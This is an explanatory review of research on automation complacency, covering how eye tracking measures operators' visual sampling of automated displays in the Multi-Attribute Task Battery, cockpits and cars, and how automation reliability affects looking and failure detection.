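# Visual sampling of automated displays as evidence of complacency and missed failures

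## What is automation complacency, and why do researchers track operators' eyes?

Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system less than some standard requires, so that the operator misses the system's failures or notices them late. The term comes from aviation safety, and researchers now also apply it to air traffic controllers, plant operators and drivers. Monitoring mostly means looking at a display or, in a car, at the road ahead. Nobody can watch everything at once, so an operator looks at one instrument, then another, and later returns to the first. Psychologists call this visual sampling. For more than two decades, researchers have recorded it with eye trackers, cameras that follow a person's gaze, to find out whether people look less at automation that works well and whether they miss more failures as a result.

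### Watching a machine do the work

When a machine takes over a task, the person who used to do it often stays on to supervise the machine. A pilot using autopilot, for example, reads the instruments and takes back the controls if the aircraft strays. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes the same arrangement in process plants, where the operator checks that the automatic system is working properly and, if it is not, takes over or calls someone more experienced.

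Bainbridge saw a contradiction in installing automatic control because it does the job better than a person, then asking a person to check that it is doing the job well. She also concluded from vigilance research, which studies how long people can keep watch for rare events, that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention on a source of information where very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can monitor the source instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working.

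In this research, reliability is the share of events that the automation handles correctly, so a system that corrects 14 malfunctions out of 16 has a reliability of 87.5%. An automation failure occurs when the automation does not do its job and the operator has to notice and step in. Some failures trigger a warning light or sound, but a silent failure triggers neither, so the operator can detect it only by looking.

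Ordinary drivers now supervise automation in their cars. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) provides the usual vocabulary, with six levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2, partial driving automation, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises it constantly. At Level 3, conditional driving automation, the driver may look away but must drive when the car requests it, according to SAE International's chart for the public (2021). A driver who reads a message is therefore neglecting the assigned job at Level 2 but not at Level 3.

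### What counts as complacency

Early definitions described complacency as a state of mind. In the 1970s, NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects incident reports from flight crews and others, had a category for complacency. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) cites the system's coding manual, which defined complacency as self-satisfaction that may lead to a lack of vigilance, based on an unjustified assumption that the system is in order. Earl Wiener, a psychologist who studied cockpit automation, described it in 1981 as a psychological state marked by a low index of suspicion.

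An incident investigator can use such a definition only by guessing at what the crew felt. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments of the following decades and worked with a definition that rests on behaviour. It has three conditions:

- a person is monitoring an automated system;
- the person monitors it less often than some standard requires;
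- performance suffers as a result.

Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, found that definitions of complacency vary but generally agree. Poor performance can mean that the operator fails to act or acts too late, and some researchers also include mistakes the operator makes by following the automation.

The condition about a standard is the hardest to apply. A pilot has many instruments to read, so each one must go unwatched some of the time. To call an operator complacent, a researcher needs to know how often that operator should have looked. The experiments that established complacency as a laboratory finding had neither this figure nor a record of how often operators did look.

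### The Multi-Attribute Task Battery

Those experiments used a simplified flight simulation called the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, or MATB. Comstock and Arnegard wrote it at NASA's Langley Research Center for an ordinary desktop computer, so that people without pilot training could take part, and described it in *The Multi-Attribute Task Battery for Human Operator Workload and Strategic Behavior Research* (1992). It is still in use. Vogl and colleagues (2024) describe a version built for the US Army's aeromedical laboratory.

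The screen shows several windows at once. The upper middle window has a tracking task, in which the participant uses a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre. The window below it shows a diagram of fuel tanks. Two main tanks drain continuously, by default at 800 units a minute, and the participant tries to hold each at 2,500 units by switching eight pumps on and off, some of which break down from time to time. The upper left window has four vertical gauges, each with a pointer that wavers around the middle of its scale. When a pointer occasionally starts to waver around a higher or lower point, the participant must notice and press that gauge's key. The complacency experiments left out the original battery's radio message task.

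Neglect shows sooner in some of these tasks than in others. The target drifts off at once if the operator stops steering it, and a tank runs low within minutes if the operator stops refilling it. The gauges fluctuate whether or not the operator looks at them, so their movement doesn't show whether they are being neglected.

To study complacency, the experimenters automated the gauges and left the tracking and fuel tasks to the participant. Normally, when a pointer shifted, a red light came on and the computer corrected the fault within four seconds. The automation's failures were all silent, meaning that the green "OK" light stayed on while the pointer kept wavering in the wrong place. If the participant did not press the right key within ten seconds of the start of the fault, the software reset the gauge and the failure counted as missed.

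### Constant and variable reliability

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the founding experiment, and the 1992 report gives an early account of it with the full method. The researchers started from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a fixed attitude to a device when they first encounter it, and that this attitude hardens each time the device behaves the same way. If so, automation should make people complacent when its success rate is constant and keep them alert when the rate changes.

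Twenty-four adults each completed four 30-minute sessions, divided into ten-minute blocks with 16 gauge malfunctions each. For participants in the constant-reliability condition, the automation corrected the same number of malfunctions in every block, 14 of 16 for half of them and 9 of 16 for the other half. In the variable-reliability condition, it alternated between the two rates every ten minutes. The experimenters told everyone to concentrate on the tracking and fuel tasks because the gauges were automated. They also said that the automation was not completely reliable and that participants had to supervise it and catch whatever it missed.

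Participants with constant reliability detected 33% of the automation failures, compared with 82% for participants with variable reliability. The two groups had done about equally well when they monitored the gauges by hand during training, and they did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes of automation. By about 20 minutes a gap had appeared, and it lasted. When the experimenters switched the automation off for the final 20 minutes of the last session, the constant-reliability group improved but still caught fewer malfunctions than the variable-reliability group.

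The researchers were surprised that, among participants with constant reliability, those whose automation left seven failures per block to catch did no better than those whose automation left two. This suggested that the automation's consistency mattered more than how good it was. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *Considering Subjective Trust and Monitoring Behavior in Assessing Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, repeated the design at the University of Toronto but did not reproduce the result. Their participants with constant low reliability detected failures about as well as those with variable reliability, and only those with constant high reliability detected them poorly. Bagheri and Jamieson suspected that their procedure differed from the original, since the published description left out details needed to copy it exactly.

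The scores for constant high reliability are also coarse. With only two failures in a block, a participant can score only 0, 50 or 100%, and a small group's average changes considerably when one person misses one more failure. Coarse scoring can't explain a difference of 49 percentage points over many blocks, but the direction of the difference is more certain than the exact figures.

In a second experiment, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh removed the tracking and fuel tasks, so participants only had to monitor the gauges. They then detected nearly every failure, whether the automation's reliability was constant or variable. This suggests that participants could recognise a shifted pointer and that steady automation alone did not make them miss it, but that they missed it when they also had to handle the tracking and fuel tasks. Parasuraman and Manzey's later general account likewise holds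 that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. They found it in both experts and novices, and found that simple practice does not remove it.

### A single failure

An autopilot that failed twice every ten minutes would be taken out of service. The 1992 report noted that its 87.5% reliability was lower than that of real equipment, which may be between 99% and 100%, but suggested that complacency could be a problem there too. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, came closer to real conditions by having the automation fail only once in a 30-minute session.

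Researchers compared three groups. One did the tracking, fuel and monitoring tasks together, another did only the monitoring, and a third did a simple visual vigilance task. Only about half of those who did all three tasks together noticed the failure. People with the same workload were better at spotting engine malfunctions when they monitored the engine without automation, so workload alone does not explain the misses.

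When participants had all three tasks to do, more of them caught a failure in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. The same was true of the simple vigilance task, which fits Bainbridge's point about the limits of keeping watch. Participants who monitored only the flight simulation's gauges noticed the failure equally well early and late. Fading vigilance may therefore be part of the explanation, but half an hour of monitoring the gauges did not produce it in people who had no other task.

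### What the detection scores leave out

Neither experiment measured where people looked. The researchers counted the failures that participants missed, inferred that the participants had monitored too little, and then used this to explain the misses. Merritt and colleagues call this kind of inference somewhat circular, because the assumed result of complacency has become part of the evidence that it exists. Neville Moray, an engineering psychologist, objected that even an operator who looks as often as anyone could reasonably expect will miss some failures.

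A rough calculation shows that participants who check the gauges at different rates can get the same detection score. Each failure in the 1993 experiment lasted at most ten seconds. Suppose that one participant looks at the gauges every 30 seconds and always recognises a shifted pointer. Another looks every ten seconds but recognises the shift only one time in three, because the pointers move constantly and a brief look may not be enough to tell. Both will catch about a third of the failures, which matches the 33% found in the experiment. The first participant would catch more by looking more often, but the second needs a gauge that is easier to read.

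People who had only the gauges to watch had near-perfect scores, which is evidence that poor recognition doesn't fully explain missed failures. It still could, because people with nothing else to do can also look at the gauges for longer each time.

The other scores from the experiment cannot show how often participants looked at the gauges. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues reported that the two groups did equally well at tracking and fuel management, and concluded that the variable-reliability group had not caught more failures because it took attention away from those tasks. It is reasonable to infer attention from performance in this way, but participants may have had attention to spare, and could then have looked at the gauges more often without losing accuracy with the joystick.

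An eye tracker records how often participants look at the gauges, whether or not they detect a failure, so researchers can measure looking separately from misses. Bagheri and Jamieson used one when they repeated the 1993 design. Participants using automation with constant high reliability looked at the gauges more often from the fourth ten-minute block onwards, the opposite of what growing complacency would produce, and their detection scores did not reflect the change.

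## How is a record of gaze turned into a measure of monitoring?

An eye tracker produces a list of coordinates that estimate where the eye was pointing at each moment. Before researchers can say that an operator checked the gauges every five seconds, they have to calibrate the tracker, group the coordinates into fixations, mark the gauges' boundaries on the display, and count how often the operator looked at them. Different choices at any of these steps can produce different figures for the same person.

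### From coordinates to fixations

Most eye trackers film the eye, usually under infrared light, with a camera that may sit on a pair of glasses or on the instrument panel. Software then estimates the direction of gaze from the position of the pupil. The researcher calibrates the tracker by asking the participant to look at a few dots in known positions, which links eye positions to places on the display. The participant then looks at more dots so that the researcher can measure the error in the estimates. *Minimal reporting guideline for research involving eye tracking (2023 edition)* (Dunn, Alexander and colleagues, 2023) includes a model calibration report with an average error of 0.8°, which is about one centimetre on a screen 70 centimetres from the eye. An error of that size hardly matters when judging whether the operator looked at a large panel, but it can cause a look at one gauge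 to be recorded as a look at the gauge beside it.

The eye moves in fast jumps, called saccades, and takes in detail during the fixations between them. Software often separates the two by the speed of the eye. In *Eye-Tracking Analysis from a Flight-Director-Use and Pilot-Monitoring Study*, Zaal, Lombaerts and colleagues recorded airline pilots in a Boeing 737 simulator at 60 gaze points a second. They counted a point as part of a fixation if the eye was moving at less than 100 degrees a second. In *Considerations When Calculating Percent Road Centre from Eye Movement Data*, Ahlstrom, Kircher and Kircher set the limit at 125 degrees a second for car drivers and also required a fixation to last more than 100 milliseconds.

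In *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 2*, Hooge, Nuthmann and colleagues (2025) cite a third study with a limit of 30 degrees a second, and warn that changing the settings can alter the number and length of fixations. They think the choice of algorithm matters little as long as it is sensitive enough and has sensible minimums, which they put at more than 60 milliseconds for a fixation and more than 1° for a saccade.

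Driving researchers usually work with glances. ISO's standard for measuring where drivers look, *Road vehicles* (2020), defines a glance as an unbroken period of gaze within one area, which may contain several fixations. It excludes apparent fixations of 120 milliseconds or less as "fly throughs", because the eye may only have been passing over the area. But *Eye tracking use in researching driver distraction*, a 2019 review, found that some publications count glances and others count fixations, so their totals are not comparable.

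### Two operators with the same dwell time

Once the researcher has drawn an area of interest around a gauge panel, the remaining measures require only simple arithmetic. In the formulas below, T is the length of the record, n is the number of glances at the area, and d₁ to dₙ are the durations of those glances. The gaps g₁ to gₙ₋₁ are the times from the end of one glance to the start of the next.

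Suppose two operators each supervise an automated gauge panel for 60 seconds while they steer a target with a joystick. Each looks at the panel 12 times for one second, and each look contains three fixations. Operator A looks once every five seconds, starting at second 2 and finishing at second 58. Operator B takes six looks, one second apart, between seconds 2 and 13, then concentrates on the joystick for 34 seconds, and takes six more looks between seconds 47 and 58.

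| Measure | Formula | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixation count | number of fixations in the area | 36 | 36 |
| Sampling rate | n ÷ T | 12 per minute | 12 per minute |
| Dwell time | D = d₁ + … + dₙ | 12 s | 12 s |
| Percentage dwell | 100 × D ÷ T | 20% | 20% |
| Mean glance duration | D ÷ n | 1 s | 1 s |
| Share of long glances | 100 × (glances over 2 s) ÷ n | 0% | 0% |
| Mean time between fixations | (g₁ + … + gₙ₋₁) ÷ (n − 1) | 4 s | 4 s |
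| Longest gap | largest of g₁ … gₙ₋₁ | 4 s | 34 s |

Only the longest gap between looks distinguishes the two operators. Suppose a gauge fails silently for ten seconds, as in the MATB experiments. Operator A looks at the panel at least once during any such failure. Operator B never looks during a failure that starts between second 13 and second 37. A ten-second failure can start at any time in the first 50 seconds and still end before the record does. Operator B therefore does not look during 24 ÷ 50, or 48%, of the possible failures.

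The same calculation works for any record. Let f be the length of the failure, T the length of the record, and u the length of each stretch without a look, including the stretches before the first look and after the last. The share of failures that get no look is the sum of (u − f) over all stretches longer than f, divided by (T − f).

The two mean gaps are equal because both operators start and finish looking at the same moments, so the same 44 seconds are divided among 11 gaps however the looks are arranged. The mean gap therefore adds little information beyond the sampling rate and dwell time. It does help identify an operator who takes a few long looks. Three four-second looks over the same period would also give 12 seconds of dwell, but a mean gap of 22 seconds.

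Aviation researchers Mumaw and Billman call the gap "neglect latency" in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*. They connect long gaps with accidents in which the crew lost track of an important change on a display they had stopped checking. Zaal's team calculated neglect latency alongside percentage dwell and noted that one can be high while the other is low. During the final approach, the pilots in their study spent 49% of the time on the primary flight display, which shows speed, attitude and altitude, when its guidance symbols were off, and 41% when they were on. The average gap hardly differed, at 2.1 seconds with the symbols off and 2.3 seconds with them on. Neither difference was statistically significant, though the one in dwell came close.

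Their data also show that gap measures depend on the length of the record, because a record of a few seconds cannot contain a long gap. In one test, the captain, who was working with the researchers, asked for a flap setting while the aircraft was still too fast. Pilots who failed the test moved the lever at once, which ended the recording, so some of them had neglect latencies of zero.

Studies also use the same names for different quantities. Operator A's mean interval between looks is four seconds from the end of one look to the start of the next, five seconds from start to start, and about 1.6 seconds from start to start if the researcher counts every fixation separately. "Dwell time" means the total time on an area in Zaal's study, but the length of a single glance in the ISO definition. For percentage dwell, *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft* (Sarter,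 2024) divides the time on one area by the time on all areas together, while the table divides it by the length of the record. If Operator A's gaze fell within the defined areas for only 48 of the 60 seconds, the same 12 seconds would be 25% by Sarter's definition and 20% by the table's.

The share of long glances is used mostly in driving research, where it describes looks away from the road. The two-second limit in the table is one possible choice. A gap in watching the road can include several glances, so it can last longer than any one of them. A driver who looks at a phone, then the speedometer, then the phone again, for 1.5 seconds each, makes no glance longer than two seconds but looks away from the road for 4.5 seconds.

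### Where one area ends and the next begins

Drawing an area of interest tightly around an object excludes looks that the tracker placed slightly off target, while drawing it generously includes looks meant for something else. Hooge and colleagues think a researcher cannot know the right size without testing how far from an object people can fixate and still identify it. For sparse displays, they recommend making the areas as large as possible, since people seldom fixate empty space. *The area-of-interest problem in eyetracking research* describes a method that assigns each fixation to the object whose centre is nearest, so that a computer can draw the borders and another laboratory can reproduce them. Instrument panels are often too crowded for wide margins, and the tracker's accuracy then limits how small an area can be. ISO suggests a minimum of about 0.5° for a typical system.

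Dividing a panel into smaller areas can reverse a conclusion. Operator A appeared safe because the whole panel counted as one area. Suppose the panel has four gauges and Operator A looks at them one at a time, in rotation. Each gauge then goes unwatched for 19 seconds at a time. By the same formula, the operator would not look at the failed gauge during an average of 45% of ten-second failures, which is almost as bad as Operator B's result for the whole panel. If a one-second look is enough to read all four gauges, treating the panel as one area is fairer. The gaze record alone may not be enough to tell which case applies, because a person fixating one gauge may also be able to read its neighbour.

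Cockpit studies differ in how they divide the displays into areas. Sarter notes that researchers can treat the primary flight display as one area, split it into airspeed, artificial horizon and other parts, or merge it with the map display. Zaal and colleagues had to treat it as one area because they had not calibrated the tracker for each pilot, so they could not tell a look at the speed scale from a look at the altitude scale.

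For automation research, the most awkward areas are those that show both the automation's status and the raw data it works from. The primary flight display shows which autopilot modes are active as well as the aircraft's speed and height. The MATB's gauge panel likewise contains both the pointers and the misleading "OK" light. An operator who kept checking only the light would have had a high sampling rate for the panel but no chance of detecting the failure. Defining separate areas for the light and the pointers would reveal this, if the tracker is accurate enough to distinguish them.

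Aircraft symbols move across an air traffic control display, so each needs an area of interest that moves with it. Otherwise, looks at the aircraft will be counted as looks at whatever lies underneath. Hooge and colleagues consider fixed areas adequate when the objects barely move.

### The road as an area of interest

In a car, researchers could count the whole windscreen as "road", or only the lane ahead. Only the wider definition counts a driver looking at a shop front through the windscreen as having eyes on the road. ISO defines total eyes-off-road time as the sum of all glances to areas other than the road scene ahead, and counts the rear-view mirror as off the road. It otherwise lets researchers set the boundary, but they must state which areas count as on or off the road.

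Percentage of gaze on the road centre, usually called percent road centre, does without a drawing of the road. The researcher finds the direction in which the driver looks most often, puts a circle with a radius of 8° around it, and calculates:

percent road centre = 100 × gaze points inside the circle ÷ all gaze points

The original definition counts only gaze points that belong to fixations. Ahlstrom and colleagues compared it with a version that counts all gaze points, using data from seven people who drove an instrumented car for about a month. The average was 44% with all gaze points and 36% with fixations only. The two measures had a correlation of 0.95, so either can show that a driver's gaze behavior has changed. But because their averages differ, a warning threshold set for one would be wrong for the other.

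For three of the seven drivers, the circle overlapped the rear-view mirror, and for one of them, nearly 10% of the gaze points counted as road were on the mirror. Ahlstrom's team attributed this mainly to calibration drift. Another weakness could matter more in a car that steers itself. The circle is placed wherever the driver looks most, so if a driver watched a screen for most of a trip, the screen would be counted as the road centre.

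Drivers also sometimes need to look away from the road ahead. In *Eye Tracking in Driver Attention Research*, Ahlström, Kircher and colleagues (2021) describe a driver who is about to cross a junction and looks right, where a cyclist is riding away. A system that codes direction records a glance away from the road ahead, and one that codes targets records a cyclist. The researchers would instead code the glance by its purpose, as a check for traffic from the right, and then ask whether the driver had also checked the left. Coding by purpose comes closer to measuring monitoring, but someone has to judge each glance by hand, so researchers need to test whether different judges agree.

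### Missing and coarse data

Eye trackers lose track of the eye when people blink, turn away or wear glasses that reflect the infrared light. Dunn and colleagues define data loss as the proportion of gaze points that are missing or unusable, so a tracker that should record 250 points a second but records only 225 usable ones has a data loss of 10%. In Zaal's study, the recordings of two of the 19 pilots, one of whom wore glasses, were too poor to use.

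Even a short loss of tracking can inflate the count of looks. If a blink of 0.2 seconds interrupts each of Operator A's looks and the software treats each interruption as a departure, 12 looks become 24. The sampling rate doubles and the mean gap falls from four seconds to about two, although the operator has done nothing different. Researchers can prevent this by joining two pieces of a look when the break between them is no longer than a blink. Long losses can lower the count, because a gap of 34 seconds may contain a look that the tracker failed to record.

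Tracking losses also bias the measure when they happen more often in one direction of gaze than in others. If a dashboard camera loses the eye mainly when the driver looks down, and the researcher excludes the missing points, the driver will seem to have watched the road more than they did.

A low sampling frequency (few gaze points per second) is less of a problem for monitoring research than for studies of the eye movements themselves. At 60 points a second, the start and end of a look are each uncertain by about 17 milliseconds, which is negligible for a look of one second. But at five points a second, the eye tracker can miss a look of 150 milliseconds because it falls between two points.

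### Looking and noticing

Even a perfect recording would show only where the eyes pointed. Mumaw and Billman list reasons why a pilot can look at an instrument and remain unaware of what it shows. Pilots' minds wander during long periods of monitoring while their eyes stay on the panel. A pilot may also look at a display while working out a complicated radio instruction. People also overlook things in plain view when they are busy with something else or expect to see something different. In the best-known demonstration, almost half of the viewers who were following the action in a video did not notice a person in a gorilla suit walk through it.

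Inferring that an operator understood a display requires a further assumption, because a pilot can read the name of an autopilot mode correctly without knowing what the aircraft will do in that mode. In one simulator study, nine pilots looked at an unsuitable mode and left it unchanged. Researchers who use gaze to measure trust must also make an assumption about why the operator looked.

People can also become aware of something without looking at it. Mumaw and Billman point out that pilots pick up movement in peripheral vision, such as a speed scale that is scrolling quickly or the other pilot reaching for a control. According to Ahlström's 2021 paper, no method can directly measure what drivers take in this way under real conditions. A driver may also hear the engine labour or feel the steering wheel turn, which an eye tracker cannot record. The MATB largely rules out monitoring by hearing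 and touch, because its participants sit at a desk and its failures are silent. Participants may still have noticed some pointer shifts in peripheral vision, although the constant wavering of the pointers would have made that difficult. Researchers studying drivers in moving cars have less reason to assume that someone who did not look at something was unaware of it.

The absence of a fixation is therefore usually better evidence that a pilot was unaware of something than a fixation is that the pilot was aware of it. Mumaw and Billman accept that awareness is unlikely without a fixation, apart from what peripheral vision supplies, but a fixation does not show that the pilot noticed the information, understood it or acted on it. They recommend adding measures that test these later steps. An experimenter can hide the display for a moment and ask the pilot for the current speed, encourage the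 crew to say aloud what they notice, or test afterwards whether they know how each mode behaves. They suggest that the right control action may be the best evidence, since a pilot who takes it has probably completed every earlier step.

### What a study has to report

Readers can compare figures from two studies only if they know how each was produced. Dunn and colleagues list 12 items to report for every eye-tracking study, including the device and software version, the sampling frequency, the calibration procedure and its error, every step of data processing, and the proportion of data lost. *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, a 2026 review, recommends reporting much the same information and specifically mentions numerical thresholds, the treatment of blinks, and excluded participants and trials. For driving studies, ISO adds a check of 5% of the collected data after recording, with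 a statistical test of how well automated coding agrees with human coding.

The guideline is a little less authoritative than its list of 27 authors suggests. Its stated foundation is a longer review of how each item affects the data, and the journal has since retracted that review (Holmqvist, Örbom and colleagues, 2024, *Retraction Note*). But the checklist itself came from discussion and votes in a working group of researchers and clinicians, and most of its items are hard to dispute, since nobody can interpret a gap between looks without knowing how much of the recording is missing.

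Dunn's checklist has no separate entry for areas of interest, but a study of monitoring should report them. The report should include a drawing of the areas with their margins and state whether the automation's status and the raw data share an area. It should also give the shortest stay that counts as a look, the total used to calculate percentages, and where a gap between looks starts and ends. The full distribution of gaps is more useful than the mean, particularly if the study also reports how long each failure remained visible, because readers can then calculate how many failures an operator had no chance of seeing.

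## Do operators look less at an automated display that rarely fails?

Operators whose automation rarely fails usually look at its display less than operators whose automation fails often. This difference can disappear when one person supervises several displays that differ in reliability. It also depends on what operators have learned about the automation, and someone who seldom looks at a display sees few of its silent failures.

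### Longer gaps with reliable automation

In their 1993 experiment, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh informally watched participants' eyes on video and saw no consistent difference in scanning between the constant- and variable-reliability groups. Bagheri and Jamieson repeated the experiment with an eye tracker that recorded gaze 30 times a second.

The 24 participants had never used the MATB. After ten minutes of training, they completed the same twelve ten-minute blocks as in the original experiment, in four groups of six: constant-high (87.5% reliability), constant-low (56.25%) and two variable groups, one starting high and the other low. Over the two hours, each participant faced 24 failures in the constant-high group, 84 in the constant-low group and 54 in the variable groups. Nobody told participants when they had missed a failure.

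The constant-high group had a longer mean time between fixations on the gauges than any other group. The constant-low and variable groups did not differ significantly. Bagheri and Jamieson do not say whether the mean includes the time between fixations within the same look, so comparisons among these groups are safer than comparisons with other studies.

The difference was large. An F ratio compares the variation between groups with the variation among people in the same group, and would be about 1 if reliability had no effect. For the gaps it was 34.60, with 3 and 20 degrees of freedom. Group membership therefore accounts for 3 × 34.60 ÷ (3 × 34.60 + 20), or about 84%, of the variance in participants' average gaps, measured on a logarithmic scale. The constant-high group also had the worst detection scores, but the F ratio for those scores was 11.92, which gives 64% by the same calculation.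 The groups therefore differed more clearly in gaze than in the coarse detection scores.

Consistency alone did not make people look less, since the constant-low automation was just as consistent as the constant-high automation. The three groups that looked more often had all spent at least half their blocks with automation that left seven failures in ten minutes. The variable groups' average gaps between looks stayed short even though their automation was highly reliable the rest of the time. The constant-high group looked less at the gauges but did not track the target or manage the fuel significantly better than the others.

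The constant-high group's average gap between looks lengthened over the first three blocks and began to shorten in the fourth, moving closer to the other groups' gaps. Bagheri and Jamieson took this shortening as evidence against complacency. But the average came from only six people, and the groups did not differ significantly in how their gaps changed over time. Participants also rated their trust in the automation and their confidence in doing each task at the end of every session. The fourth block was the first after this questionnaire, and being asked how well they could monitor the gauges may have prompted them to look more.

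### A correlation from repeated blocks

Longer gaps correlated with poorer detection (−0.57 over 189 observations). Each observation was one participant's average gap and detection score in one block. Twenty-four participants completing twelve blocks each should give 288 observations, but Bagheri and Jamieson do not explain why 99 are missing.

The 189 observations are also not independent, because they come from only 24 people. Someone who rarely looks at the gauges in one block will probably look rarely in the next, so the second block adds little new evidence. If all 189 observations were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.47 to −0.66. If each person counted as a single observation, it would run from −0.22 to −0.79. The correct width is probably between these two.

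Another problem is that Bagheri and Jamieson gave only a correlation for all the groups combined. The constant-high group had both the longest gaps and the lowest detection scores, so combining the groups would produce a negative correlation even if, within each group, people who looked more often caught no more failures. Calculating the correlation separately within each group, or comparing each person's own blocks, would avoid this.

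### Ratings of trust and confidence

The 1993 researchers had suggested that trust might rise and fall with the automation's successes and failures, but they reported no measurements of it. Bagheri and Jamieson asked for trust ratings on a ten-point scale and found no significant difference between the groups or over time. They concluded that poor monitoring might not reflect excessive trust.

This is weak evidence that the groups trusted the automation equally, because the test had a statistical power of only 0.3 and would miss a real difference of the assumed size about seven times in ten. Higher individual trust ratings went with longer gaps between looks (a correlation of 0.34) and with lower detection (−0.39), but these correlations come from repeated measurements of the same 24 people, so they are less certain than they appear.

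The constant-high group had the least confidence in its ability to monitor the gauges, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Bagheri and Jamieson suggested that these participants knew the automation was imperfect, saw few failures and suspected that they were missing some. That suspicion could also explain why they began to look more often.

### Automation that misses events or raises false alarms

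The automation in that experiment both detected and corrected malfunctions. Many real systems only alert the operator, and they can miss events or raise false alarms. Joachim Meyer, who studies how people respond to warnings, distinguishes reliance from compliance. Operators rely on an alarm when they don't check the gauges while it is silent, and comply with it when they check them promptly after it sounds. Meyer expected missed events to reduce reliance and false alarms to reduce compliance.

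In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) tested this with 39 student pilots. Each pilot flew a simulated drone to a series of targets, searched an image of the ground for other targets, and watched a set of gauges for ten system failures. One group had no alerts, and another had an auditory alert that was always right. A third group's alert gave three false alarms and missed one failure, while a fourth group's gave one false alarm and missed three failures. The researchers called both imperfect alerts 60% reliable. They told the pilots whether their alert was perfect and, if not, which kind of error to expect.

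| Alert | Gaze on the gauges | Gaze on the ground image | Time to first look at the gauges |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0% | 50.0% | 19 s |
| Always right | 5.7% | 58.7% | 4.5 s |
| Mostly false alarms | 11.3% | 56.4% | 16 s |
| Mostly misses | 18.6% | 45.5% | 4.0 s |

The gaze percentages come from quieter periods of flight, and the times come from busy periods. Timing started at the alert, or at the start of the failure for pilots who had no alert.

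Pilots with a perfect alert looked at the gauges less than half as much of the time as pilots with no alert. Pilots whose alert missed events looked at the gauges more than pilots with no alert, though this difference was significant only on a one-sided test. They also responded to the alert as quickly as pilots with a perfect alert. This supports Meyer's account, because the misses made them watch the gauges while the alert was silent without making them doubt the alert when it came.

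False alarms had a wider effect than Meyer's distinction predicts. They delayed the first look, as expected. But pilots who received them also looked at the gauges about as much as pilots who had no alert, even though the alert missed only one failure in ten. Wickens and colleagues suggested that false alarms make operators distrust the alert in general, so they keep checking even when it is silent.

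The exact percentages need some caution because the shares of gaze, including the navigation display and message box, add up to between 104% and 111%, and the researchers do not explain why. The comparisons also involve only seven or eight pilots per group. The contrast between the perfect alert and no alert is the most secure result.

### Between occasional and frequent misses

Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2014), in *Operators' Adaptation to Imperfect Automation*, used smaller steps in reliability. They divided 65 students into five groups, and each group used the MATB for three ten-minute blocks. Four groups had a red warning light that never gave a false alarm but missed one, two, four or five of the 16 malfunctions in a block (reliabilities of 93.75%, 87.5%, 75% and 68.75%). The participant had to find the faulty gauge and reset it. The fifth group had no warning light.

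The groups with the two most reliable alarms looked at the gauges for the smallest share of the time, and this share stayed steady throughout. The 75% group's share was also steady but somewhat higher. The 68.75% group looked more at the gauges from block to block, as did the group without an alarm, and looked less at the tracking task.

Onnasch and colleagues expected people with reliable alarms to look less as they gained experience, but this did not happen within half an hour. The groups came to differ because people with the least reliable alarm learned to look more. A difference in gaze at the end of an experiment therefore does not show that people with reliable automation started looking less. Researchers need measurements from several points in the session, and a group without automation, to find out which group changed.

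The warning light could have distorted the comparison because it drew people's eyes to the gauges, and the most reliable alarm lit more often (15 times per block) than the least reliable (11 times). Onnasch's team therefore analysed the periods with and without an alarm separately. The groups watched the gauges differently only when the light was off and the operator had to decide whether to check for a missed event.

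Looking increased in the 68.75% group but not in the 75% group, though the first group's alarm missed only one more malfunction in ten minutes. The researchers connected this to Wickens and Dixon's pooled analysis of 22 studies, which estimated that automation stops being useful below about 70% reliability. The confidence interval for that estimate is 65% to 75%, which includes both groups, so the experiment does not establish a threshold between them. It does show that people may look at an alarm that catches more than two-thirds of malfunctions as much as they would look at unaided gauges.

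### Finding a fault and fixing it

In *Effect of Imperfect Information and Action Automation on Attentional Allocation*, Avril, Valéry and colleagues (2021) separated information automation, which helps the operator know what is happening, from action automation, which carries out the response. The original MATB automation had combined the two. Ninety-six people used the MATB while each function worked at 0%, 56.25%, 87.5% or 100% reliability.

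Participants spent the least time looking at the monitoring task when the information automation was most reliable. The reliability of the action automation had no effect on looking time. One explanation is that people look at a display mainly to find events that nothing else will reveal. If operators can count on being told about every fault, an unreliable repair function requires an extra keypress but no extra checking. In Bagheri and Jamieson's experiment, when the automation failed to correct a fault, it also failed to announce it, so the large difference they found may have come from the missing announcements rather than the missing repairs.

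### One person, several displays

In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues, 2019), 96 people supervised simulated drones. Each person monitored three automated displays, which were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable, under both low and high workload.

Participants divided their gaze about equally among all three displays throughout the experiment, although the 70% display got 30% of events wrong and the best display got 5% wrong. If they had adjusted their looking to each display, they should have looked most at the 70% display. How well they detected failures also changed little with a display's reliability.

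Foroughi and colleagues interpret this as system-wide trust, meaning that people form one opinion of the automation as a whole and apply it to every part. The three displays had an average reliability of about 83%, so an operator who judged them together would watch the most reliable one more than its reliability warranted and the least reliable one less. This could also explain why reliability had such a clear effect in experiments with one automated display, where people can adjust to the system's overall reliability without having to tell good displays from bad ones.

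People could divide their gaze equally without thinking this way. Participants may have looked at the displays in a fixed order out of habit, or tried to judge each display separately without working out which was worst. Identifying the worst display would have been difficult, because they overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms and so lost much of the evidence about how the displays differed. A stronger test would be to make one display less reliable and see whether people also look more at the others.

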